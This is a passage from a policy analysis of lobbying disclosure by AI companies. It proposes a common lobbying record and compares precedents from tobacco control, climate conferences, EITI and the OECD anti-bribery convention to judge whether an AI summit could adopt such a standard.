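| Official | The industry minister, Ottawa | Minimal |
| Measure and subject | Frontier Model Testing Bill, clause 9; code "testing" | Minimal |
| Position | Opposes the clause | Minimal |
| Wording sought | Developers "may" submit a model to an outside evaluator, instead of "must" | Full |
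| Document | Two-page paper, attached | Full |
| Who spoke | The chief executive, and a consultant who worked for the ministry until 2025 | Full |
| Spending | C$180,000 on AI lobbying in Canada, April to June | Full |
| Money to others | C$25,000 to a trade association lobbying on the same bill | Full |
| Political donations | None | Full |
| Related promise | The company's published pledge to support outside testing | Full |

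Now suppose that on 3 June Corvane's British subsidiary tells a minister in London that it supports compulsory outside testing. With monthly reporting, both records would be public by 15 July. A reader could search for the parent company's code and the subject "testing" and find both positions, one against and one in favour. Without the shared code and subject list, the reader would have to know both subsidiaries' names and guess which bills to look up.

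The contrast would not prove that Corvane was being dishonest, because the British plan might involve a free two-week test by a public institute, while the Canadian bill required a private test lasting three months. The attached papers would show whether the company gave this difference as its reason. A legislator in Ottawa could then ask whether Corvane would accept the British arrangement, which is a more useful question than whether it supports safety.

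The "related promise" field comes from an unusual clause in the OECD text, which asks governments to ensure that companies' lobbying matches their commitments on responsible business conduct. Governments should not punish a company for changing its mind about a law. But if a company promised outside testing at a summit and then lobbied against such testing, the public should be able to see both facts in one place.

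### The minimal and full versions

The minimal version would show that Corvane met the minister, which clause it discussed and which side it took, which is already more than most registers require. It would omit the replacement wording Corvane wanted, what it spent, and its consultant's recent work for the ministry. The full version includes these details but takes more work to complete and raises harder questions about confidentiality. For example, a position paper might describe an unreleased model. The OECD accepts exemptions for confidential and market-sensitive information, so a company could black out that passage and give a reason.

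*The Case for Lobbying Transparency* (Zerbini, 2026) offers a theoretical argument that the minimal version is enough. In its model, a politician chooses between two policies while an interest group that prefers one tries to influence the choice. Competent politicians know which policy is right and choose it. Less competent ones may follow the group's slanted evidence or, if nobody lobbies them, pick whatever makes them look competent. Voters who know whether the group lobbied can judge the choice more accurately, and the group may have to reveal more information to get the policy it wants. Publishing the group's report adds nothing in the model, because voters would still draw the same conclusion about which choice signals competence.

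The result depends on voters being able to tell what the group wants. With AI companies they often can't, because American filings don't give a company's position, so the minimal record has to include it. Zerbini's politicians also choose between only two policies, whereas a real bill may have a hundred clauses, and a company that supports the bill may be trying to remove its most important clause. The full version is worth the extra work for frontier developers and other large organisations, while the minimal one is adequate for everyone else.

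Katsaitis warns that registers listing little more than who gained access to an institution can help lobbyists look ethical without changing how they behave. A seven-item record that includes the clause and the position largely avoids this problem.

### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Most of the evidence concerns whether people report, who reads the reports, and what the public thinks of them. The evidence is much weaker on whether disclosure changes the laws governments pass.

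The United States tightened its lobbying rules in 2007, and many lobbyists then left the register. OMB Watch's *Study Reveals the Focus on Lobbyists Could be Flawed* counted 18,315 termination reports from January 2008 onwards and 15,310 reactivations, a net loss of 3,005. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014), the reasons people in the industry most often gave for the decline were the 2007 law and President Obama's ethics rules, which restricted jobs for lobbyists. *Lobbying Moves into the Shadows* found that, of the lobbyists registered in 2012 but not in 2013, at least 46% were still at the same firm and another 15% worked in the same industry. Some may have stopped lobbying, but probably not all of them did.

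Lobbying firms also benefit from hiring people who never register. *Shadow Lobbyists* (2023) studied former congressional officials who joined American lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists, and found that the firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20%. These officials may have been advising on strategy or staying under the 20% limit, so the finding doesn't prove that they broke the law. It does show that clients pay for influence that doesn't appear in the register. A rule that counts contacts would cover a former official who telephones a senator, but not one who only tells a colleague what to say.

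Enforcement seems to improve reporting. Maryland Smith Research (2025) describes a study of compliance after prosecutors pursued Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, for breaking FARA. The researchers compared compliance with FARA to compliance with the ordinary lobbying law, which the case did not concern. Corporate lobbyists' compliance with FARA rose substantially and stayed higher. Hurst, one of the researchers, expects lobbyists to report less now that the Justice Department has signalled lighter enforcement. One well-known prosecution would probably help an AI standard more than a longer disclosure form would.

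Investors seem to have thought the 2007 law would make lobbying less valuable. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that shares in companies that spent more on lobbying fell further around the time of the change. But the same law restricted gifts and lengthened the wait before former senators could lobby, so the fall can't be attributed to disclosure alone. Companies can also redirect their spending. *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) found that limits on campaign contributions pushed American companies to spend more on other political activity, including lobbying. A strict rule on meetings could similarly push AI companies to spend more on think tanks and advertising, which is a good reason for the full version to cover payments to other groups.

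Officials read lobbying registers, but not often. Fitzpatrick and Coen (2025), in *How do policy-makers engage with lobbying registers*, surveyed 207 policymakers in Ireland and 210 in France. Among those who answered, 66% of unelected officials and 57% of elected ones had looked at their national register. About 61% of these readers looked only once or twice a year, and two people looked every week. These figures may be too high, because only 12.4% of the Irish and 6.1% of the French replied, and people who care about lobbying rules were probably more likely to reply. Lobbyists also read registers. Crepaz surveyed more than 300 Irish interest groups for *To inform, strategise, collaborate, or compete* (2020), and Fitzpatrick and Coen note that these groups also consulted the register rarely but strategically. An AI company could study its rivals' position papers in the same way, and so could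 a charity preparing to answer them.

Martinsson (2025), in *Political Judgment above Transparency*, ran a survey experiment with 1,659 Swedish politicians. Secrecy put some of them off working with a group, but most were more concerned about having to accept the group's proposals without using their own judgement.

Governments should not expect a register to restore public trust. Crepaz (2024), in *Lobbying transparency and attitudes towards interest groups*, showed some of 569 Irish participants a copy of a lobbying register, with either a little or a lot of detail, and compared their attitudes with those of a control group. Neither version changed how much people trusted businesses and charities or how corrupt they thought these organisations were. This should reassure companies that fear disclosure would lower trust in them. But the register entries were deliberately neutral, and a record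 showing that a company had lobbied against its own safety pledge could well produce a different reaction.

Bitonti's *From Transparency to Deliberation* argues that disclosure also does little about unequal power between lobbyists. A register might show that developers had 40 meetings on a medical AI bill and patients' groups had one, but it would not give the patients' groups more meetings. Bitonti proposes that officials list everyone with an interest in a decision, let them debate it on a public platform, and then explain in writing how they reached their conclusion. The OECD's footprint would provide the written explanation, and a common lobbying record would supply some of the facts officials need to compile the list.

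## Could governments agree on a lobbying disclosure standard at a summit?

Governments could probably agree on a limited standard requiring everyone attending a summit to declare who employs and pays them. Willing countries could also adopt a common standard for their lobbying registers, though this would take a year or two. A binding international rule is unlikely before the 2030s. These are guesses, because no government, campaign group or scholar appears to have proposed lobbying disclosure as the outcome of an AI summit.

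### The nearest existing proposals

Critics of corporate influence have asked for related changes. The groups that protested about the Bletchley Park summit called it a "closed door event" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*), but they complained mainly about who had been left out. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* calls for talks to be held in the open and for civil society to help design the agenda. Bram Vranken, a campaigner quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), was speaking only about the EU when he compared technology companies to tobacco companies, which governments eventually stopped from lobbying health officials.

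The closest academic proposal is in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues. They listed 27 ways an industry can influence regulation for its own benefit and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Their remedies include declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making. A summit could easily adapt that idea, although they don't suggest it. They accept that their results can't show whether any of these tactics changed a law.

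Governments have tried to control or expose corporate influence in other fields, and four of those attempts are useful guides.

### Tobacco: keeping the industry out

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that governments adopted in 2003, requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, trace Article 5.3 to research on tobacco companies' internal documents, first published in 1995. The companies had known for decades that their products were addictive and caused cancer, and had promoted voluntary agreements that they knew did not work.

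Those revelations helped start work on a treaty in 1996. A network of more than 100 campaign groups pressed for it, according to Corporate Accountability's *Global tobacco treaty unanimously adopted*. Negotiators finished the text on 1 March 2003. *U.S. Move to Gut Tobacco Treaty Would Benefit Only the Tobacco Industry* (Wilkenfeld, 2003) criticized the United States for asking other countries to reopen the talks weeks before governments were due to adopt the treaty. Governments still adopted it unanimously, but they didn't agree on guidelines for Article 5.3 until 2008.

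The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* recommend that governments register tobacco lobbyists and require companies to report their spending on lobbying and political contributions. They go further than disclosure, recommending that officials meet the industry only when "strictly necessary" and that governments reject voluntary agreements with it. If governments had applied the rule against voluntary agreements to AI companies, they could not have accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.

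The tobacco guidelines assume an "irreconcilable conflict" between cigarette makers and public health, whereas most governments want AI companies to succeed. Gilmore and colleagues would reply that the conflict comes from companies' duty to maximise profit, and that the product determines only how much harm results. They think companies should have no part in developing policies that affect their sales, though governments may need to consult them on how to carry those policies out. This rule is hard to apply to frontier models because governments need the developers' knowledge to decide what to test. Disclosure is easier to justify than excluding companies, since it doesn't depend on treating them as enemies of the public.

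Members of the tobacco convention report on their own progress and campaigners publish a rival assessment, but the results are modest. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, cite an analysis that found governments had carried out only 16% of the recommendations in the convention's guidelines. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* found a register of lobbyists in 14 of the 100 countries it covers. Scores had worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34.

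One reason is that officials outside health ministries often think Article 5.3 is not their responsibility. Ralston and colleagues describe this problem in Uganda, whose tobacco law is otherwise considered a success. AI companies also lobby ministries of trade, energy and defence, so a standard that applied only to the technology ministry would miss much of their lobbying.

### A one-page form that took four years

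The tobacco convention's members have also tried to find out who attends their meetings. In 2014 they asked the small group of officials who run their conferences to suggest ways to make national delegations more transparent. They failed to agree on a plan in New Delhi in 2016, partly because some governments did not want their representatives to have to sign declarations. They reached a decision in Geneva in 2018.

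WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018) contains the draft form they considered. Each delegate would declare that they had not worked for the tobacco industry in the past five years and had no professional or financial ties to it. Delegates who could not declare this could explain why. The form was voluntary for governments and compulsory for non-governmental organisations, which was the wrong way round if the concern was companies influencing the government delegates who negotiate.

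Corporate Accountability (2025) describes the final decision as a requirement for governments too, but not all of them comply. At the 2024 conference, countries from Africa, the Americas and South-East Asia were still urging the rest to submit their forms.

Even a complete set of forms would miss some lobbying. During the New Delhi conference, Philip Morris International held secret meetings with delegates at a hotel an hour away, according to Corporate Accountability's *Maximizing transparency and strengthening industry accountability through the global tobacco treaty*. A declaration that covers only people with a badge would not disclose such meetings.

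### Climate conferences: who is in the room?

In June 2023, after 28 years of UN climate conferences, the organisers announced that they would publish a much fuller list of participants. Campaign groups worried about fossil fuel lobbyists had pressed for the change. One campaigner told Inside Climate News that disclosing an affiliation would be mandatory (*UN Adds New Disclosure Requirements For Upcoming COP28*). But The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that participants can refuse to state the nature of their affiliation, and the list then records that they "declined to disclose".

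Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* found that 6,209 participants at the 2024 conference, about 15% of the total, took that option. More than 90% of them held national badges. A year later in Brazil, Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* found that 54% of people in national delegations gave no type of affiliation or chose a vague one such as "Guest". The two figures count different things, so they do not show a rise, but in both years the gap in disclosure was largest among governments' own guests.

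CTV News' *UN requires delegates at climate talks to reveal affiliation* reported in 2023 that campaigners had also wanted participants to say who paid for their trip. The organisers added that question for the Brazil conference. However, the UN climate secretariat's page *Changes to the registration system and process* describes it as optional, and it does not apply to national delegations.

Disclosure has not kept lobbyists away. The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out linked 3.8% of participants at the climate talks in Brazil to fossil fuel interests, the largest share it had recorded. Arab News' *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* points out that the fuller lists make comparisons with earlier years difficult. The rule has made such counts more reliable and shown which governments prefer not to answer. Russia, Mexico, South Africa and Tanzania disclosed no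 affiliation for any of their delegates.

### Oil payments and foreign bribes

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) covers payments that oil, gas and mining companies make to governments. Campaigners had shown that large sums were disappearing in countries such as Angola, and in 2002 a coalition called Publish What You Pay began demanding disclosure. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, launched the initiative that autumn, and governments, companies and campaigners agreed on its principles at a London conference in June 2003.

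Countries join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) voluntarily but must then follow common rules. Companies publish what they paid the government, the government publishes what it received, and an independent administrator investigates any difference. An international board checks each country's work and can suspend it. This system took much longer to build than the principles did, and no country passed the full check until 2009. More than 50 countries now take part. In Nigeria, EITI audits identified billions of dollars in unpaid revenue. Evidence that the initiative has reduced corruption overall is mixed, and governments can leave when the checks become uncomfortable, as Azerbaijan did in 2017 after the board suspended it.

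The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is the only one of the four precedents that the United States led. After hundreds of American companies admitted making questionable payments, Congress banned bribery of foreign officials in 1977. American exporters then complained of losing contracts to European rivals, some of which could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. The United States spent years pressing other rich countries to adopt the same rule, and they signed the convention in December 1997.

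Members of the convention review each other's laws and enforcement, and the country under review cannot block the final report. This pressure has changed laws. Britain, for example, replaced its bribery rules in 2010 after repeated criticism. But enforcement has remained uneven, and many members have prosecuted few companies or none.

| Precedent | Who pushed it | How long it took | Who checks | Main result |
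|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, Article 5.3 | Researchers, campaigners and many governments | 7 years to the treaty, 5 more to the guidelines | Governments report on themselves; campaigners score them | A widely accepted principle, with 16% of recommendations carried out |
| Climate conference lists | Campaign groups | 28 years from the first conference | Campaigners and journalists, using the published list | Better counts of lobbyists; many delegates still decline to answer |
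| EITI | Campaign groups, then Britain | About a year to the principles, 7 to the first country's full approval | An independent administrator and an international board | Public payment records in more than 50 countries |
| Anti-Bribery Convention | The United States | 20 years from the American law | Other members | Foreign bribery a crime in more than 40 countries, with uneven enforcement |

The voluntary initiative reached agreement fastest, and its check is stricter than the tobacco treaty's, though the treaty is legally binding. Governments should therefore not wait for a treaty before adopting a lobbying standard, but the standard needs someone outside government to compare the records.

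The bribery case is less encouraging because American companies had a commercial reason to want their foreign rivals bound by the same rule. A company that reports its lobbying in Ottawa doesn't lose customers to one that lobbies secretly in Delhi, so businesses are unlikely to demand a common lobbying standard.

### Why a summit might take it up

The best argument for a lobbying standard is that it would work even if the countries where the developers are based did not join. Canada can require a Californian company to report a meeting with a Canadian minister, even though it cannot inspect the company's laboratory. The absence of the United States and China badly weakened the Paris Call, but it would matter much less for a lobbying standard.

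Checking is also simple, because companies' reports can be compared with ministers' diaries without access to model weights. Many countries already have lobbying registers, and even imperfect ones are useful. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* used American filings to calculate that the number of lobbyists working on AI had risen by 168% in three years, which would be impossible in a country without a register.

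Governments also particularly need this information now because AI companies are asking for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. Companies also make their case in private, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by the Dutch research group SOMO. With a common record, a minister could check whether a company's public proposal matched what its lobbyists wanted in other capitals.

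### Why it might not belong there

A lobbying register would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a weapon. If governments met because of a danger like that, they should spend their time on testing, incident reporting and shutdown. Nobody calls an emergency summit over lobbying disclosure, though it could affect which rules governments adopt a year later.

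Time is the next difficulty. Suppose officials have ten hours to settle a declaration. If they spend two hours arguing about who counts as a lobbyist, they lose a fifth of their time. The tobacco negotiators' four years suggest that the argument would take longer than that. A host could avoid the problem by requiring the disclosures in the registration form, which it controls, rather than in the negotiated text.

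National laws differ too. A shared record format would overcome some of the differences, but it would not help in China and India, where the law doesn't require lobbying records.

The companies would also be present. Nine heads of AI companies were due at the G7 leaders' working lunch on AI in June 2026, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). A host that wants their signatures on a safety pledge may hesitate to ask what else they have been requesting from governments. But the companies want access to leaders at least as much as leaders want them to attend, and few chief executives would turn down such a lunch to avoid filling in a disclosure form. A small country hosting its first summit might be less sure than France, the G7 host, that they would still come.

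A less obvious risk is false reassurance. Gilmore and colleagues point out that declaring a conflict of interest does not remove it and can even increase the bias the declaration is supposed to reveal. Their evidence comes from science and medicine, but officials could likewise treat a company's advice as safe because the company has disclosed its interests.

On balance, lobbying disclosure is worth including only if it takes almost no time from the main subject. That favours having the host set a rule at an emergency summit and leaving a fuller standard to a scheduled meeting, such as the one in Geneva in June 2027.

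### Where the main powers would probably stand

No major power appears to have taken a position on this idea, so the judgements below are inferences from their laws, their statements on AI and their conduct in the four earlier cases.

**The United States** would need to change its law least, because its companies already report their lobbying costs every quarter. But the Trump administration rejects global AI rules, and the country has a poor record on similar agreements. It never ratified the tobacco convention, stopped implementing EITI in 2017 and paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law for several months in 2025. The government would almost certainly refuse a binding rule. It might tolerate a voluntary format based on companies' existing reports, and it would have little reason to stop its officials from filling in a host's form.

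**China** has no lobbying register and is unlikely to create one at the request of other governments. It joined the tobacco convention even though the Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker, but the convention's Article 5.3 applies only "in accordance with national law", which gives governments wide discretion. China might accept a declaration form at a UN meeting if every delegation had to complete it. It would probably dismiss a standard written by a few Western countries as another case of a small group making rules for everyone.

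**The European Union** is the most likely supporter among the large economies. It has a lobbying register, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed common rules for lobbying on behalf of foreign governments. But it could hesitate because it is trying to reduce the burden of its digital laws, and has postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tabassi and colleagues note. It could also hesitate because national governments would have to disclose lobbying of their own ministries. This could be sensitive in France, because the developer Mistral AI put a former minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, in charge of its EU relations.

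**Britain** matters because it will lead the G20 in 2027. It would probably support publishing details of ministers' meetings, which it already does, and resist anything that exposed the gaps in its lobbying register. The University of Bath's *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* recommends a legally binding public register of all lobbying. If the government accepted that advice, it could propose a common standard without asking other countries to do more than it does itself, as it would be doing now.

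**India** would probably accept voluntary wording, as it did in the New Delhi Declaration, and avoid a new law.

Smaller countries may be better candidates to lead. Finland, which helped launch the Call for Control, opened a lobbying register in 2024, and Norway hosts EITI's secretariat. Canada, Germany and Ireland also signed the Call, and their lobbying registers cover companies' own staff.

### Three versions compared

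| Version | What it would take | Who could block it | What the public would learn | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by people attending a summit | A registration form | Only the host | Who was there, who paid them and what they asked delegations to change | Good, as early as Geneva in June 2027 |
| Voluntary standard among willing countries | A shared record format and a small body to check it | Nobody, though each country can stay out | Meetings, clauses and positions in the countries that join | Fair, within one or two years |
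| Binding rule | A treaty and new national laws | Any country that refuses to ratify, for itself; a few large ones in practice | The same facts in more countries, with penalties for hiding them | Poor before the 2030s |

**Disclosures by participants.** The host would ask all participants to disclose their employer, who paid for their trip, and any paid work they had done for an AI company in the past five years. Companies would also list any changes to the draft declaration that they had requested from a delegation. If 250 people attended, as at Bridgetown, and each spent ten minutes on the form, the total time would be about 42 hours.

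The tobacco form would need one change for AI. It asks delegates to declare that they have no ties to the industry, which makes sense when governments want to keep the industry out. Many of the best people in government AI institutes used to work for developers, so an AI form should ask them to list such ties without treating the ties as misconduct.

The climate lists show that the rule would fail unless it applied to people with national badges and rejected "Guest" as an answer. It should also cover meetings with delegates outside the venue, or companies could avoid it by meeting them at a nearby hotel. Refusing entry to someone who won't complete the form is reasonable. Nobody should lose the right to approach their own government for failing to register, but a summit is invitation-only, and someone who doesn't attend can still write to a minister.

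Switzerland could introduce all this for the Geneva summit without asking other governments to approve a text, and its promise about sponsors is a step in that direction. Campaigners can't assume it will do so, though, because Expose Tobacco's index ranks it among the three worst of 100 countries for interference by tobacco companies.

The main limitation is that a summit lasts two days. Most of the bargaining over a declaration happens in the preceding weeks, and most lobbying on AI laws has nothing to do with summits.

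Under a voluntary standard, a group of countries would promise to collect the same minimal record of each lobbying contact. They could borrow EITI's method. Each country would have a year to start publishing, an independent administrator would compare companies' reports with officials' diaries, and a board would suspend countries that stopped cooperating.

Ten countries would be enough to start, perhaps including Canada, Germany, Ireland, Finland and France. The OECD already collects information on its members' lobbying registers, so its staff could do the checking and no new organisation would be needed.

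The weakness is that countries with good registers would join first and learn the least about their own politics, while those with the most hidden lobbying would stay away. EITI partly overcame this problem because some poorer countries joined to reassure lenders and donors. Governments could create a similar incentive by giving members' companies and researchers easier access to shared AI testing facilities, but that would link two subjects that are already difficult on their own.

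A binding treaty would give the standard legal force and make it harder for a government to drop after an election, but it would take years. It would also affect how every government deals with its own companies and critics, and American courts would limit what the United States could accept even if a future president wanted to join.

A summit could at most tell officials to start drafting a binding rule. The better way to get one is probably to start with a voluntary standard. Eight years after Blair launched EITI, the US Congress ordered oil and mining companies listed on American stock exchanges to publish their payments to governments, and the EU adopted a similar law in 2013. By then those companies were used to reporting such payments, and legislators had working examples to copy. This progress can be fragile. In 2017 Congress cancelled the regulation that put the American law into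 effect, and the weaker replacement took almost four more years.
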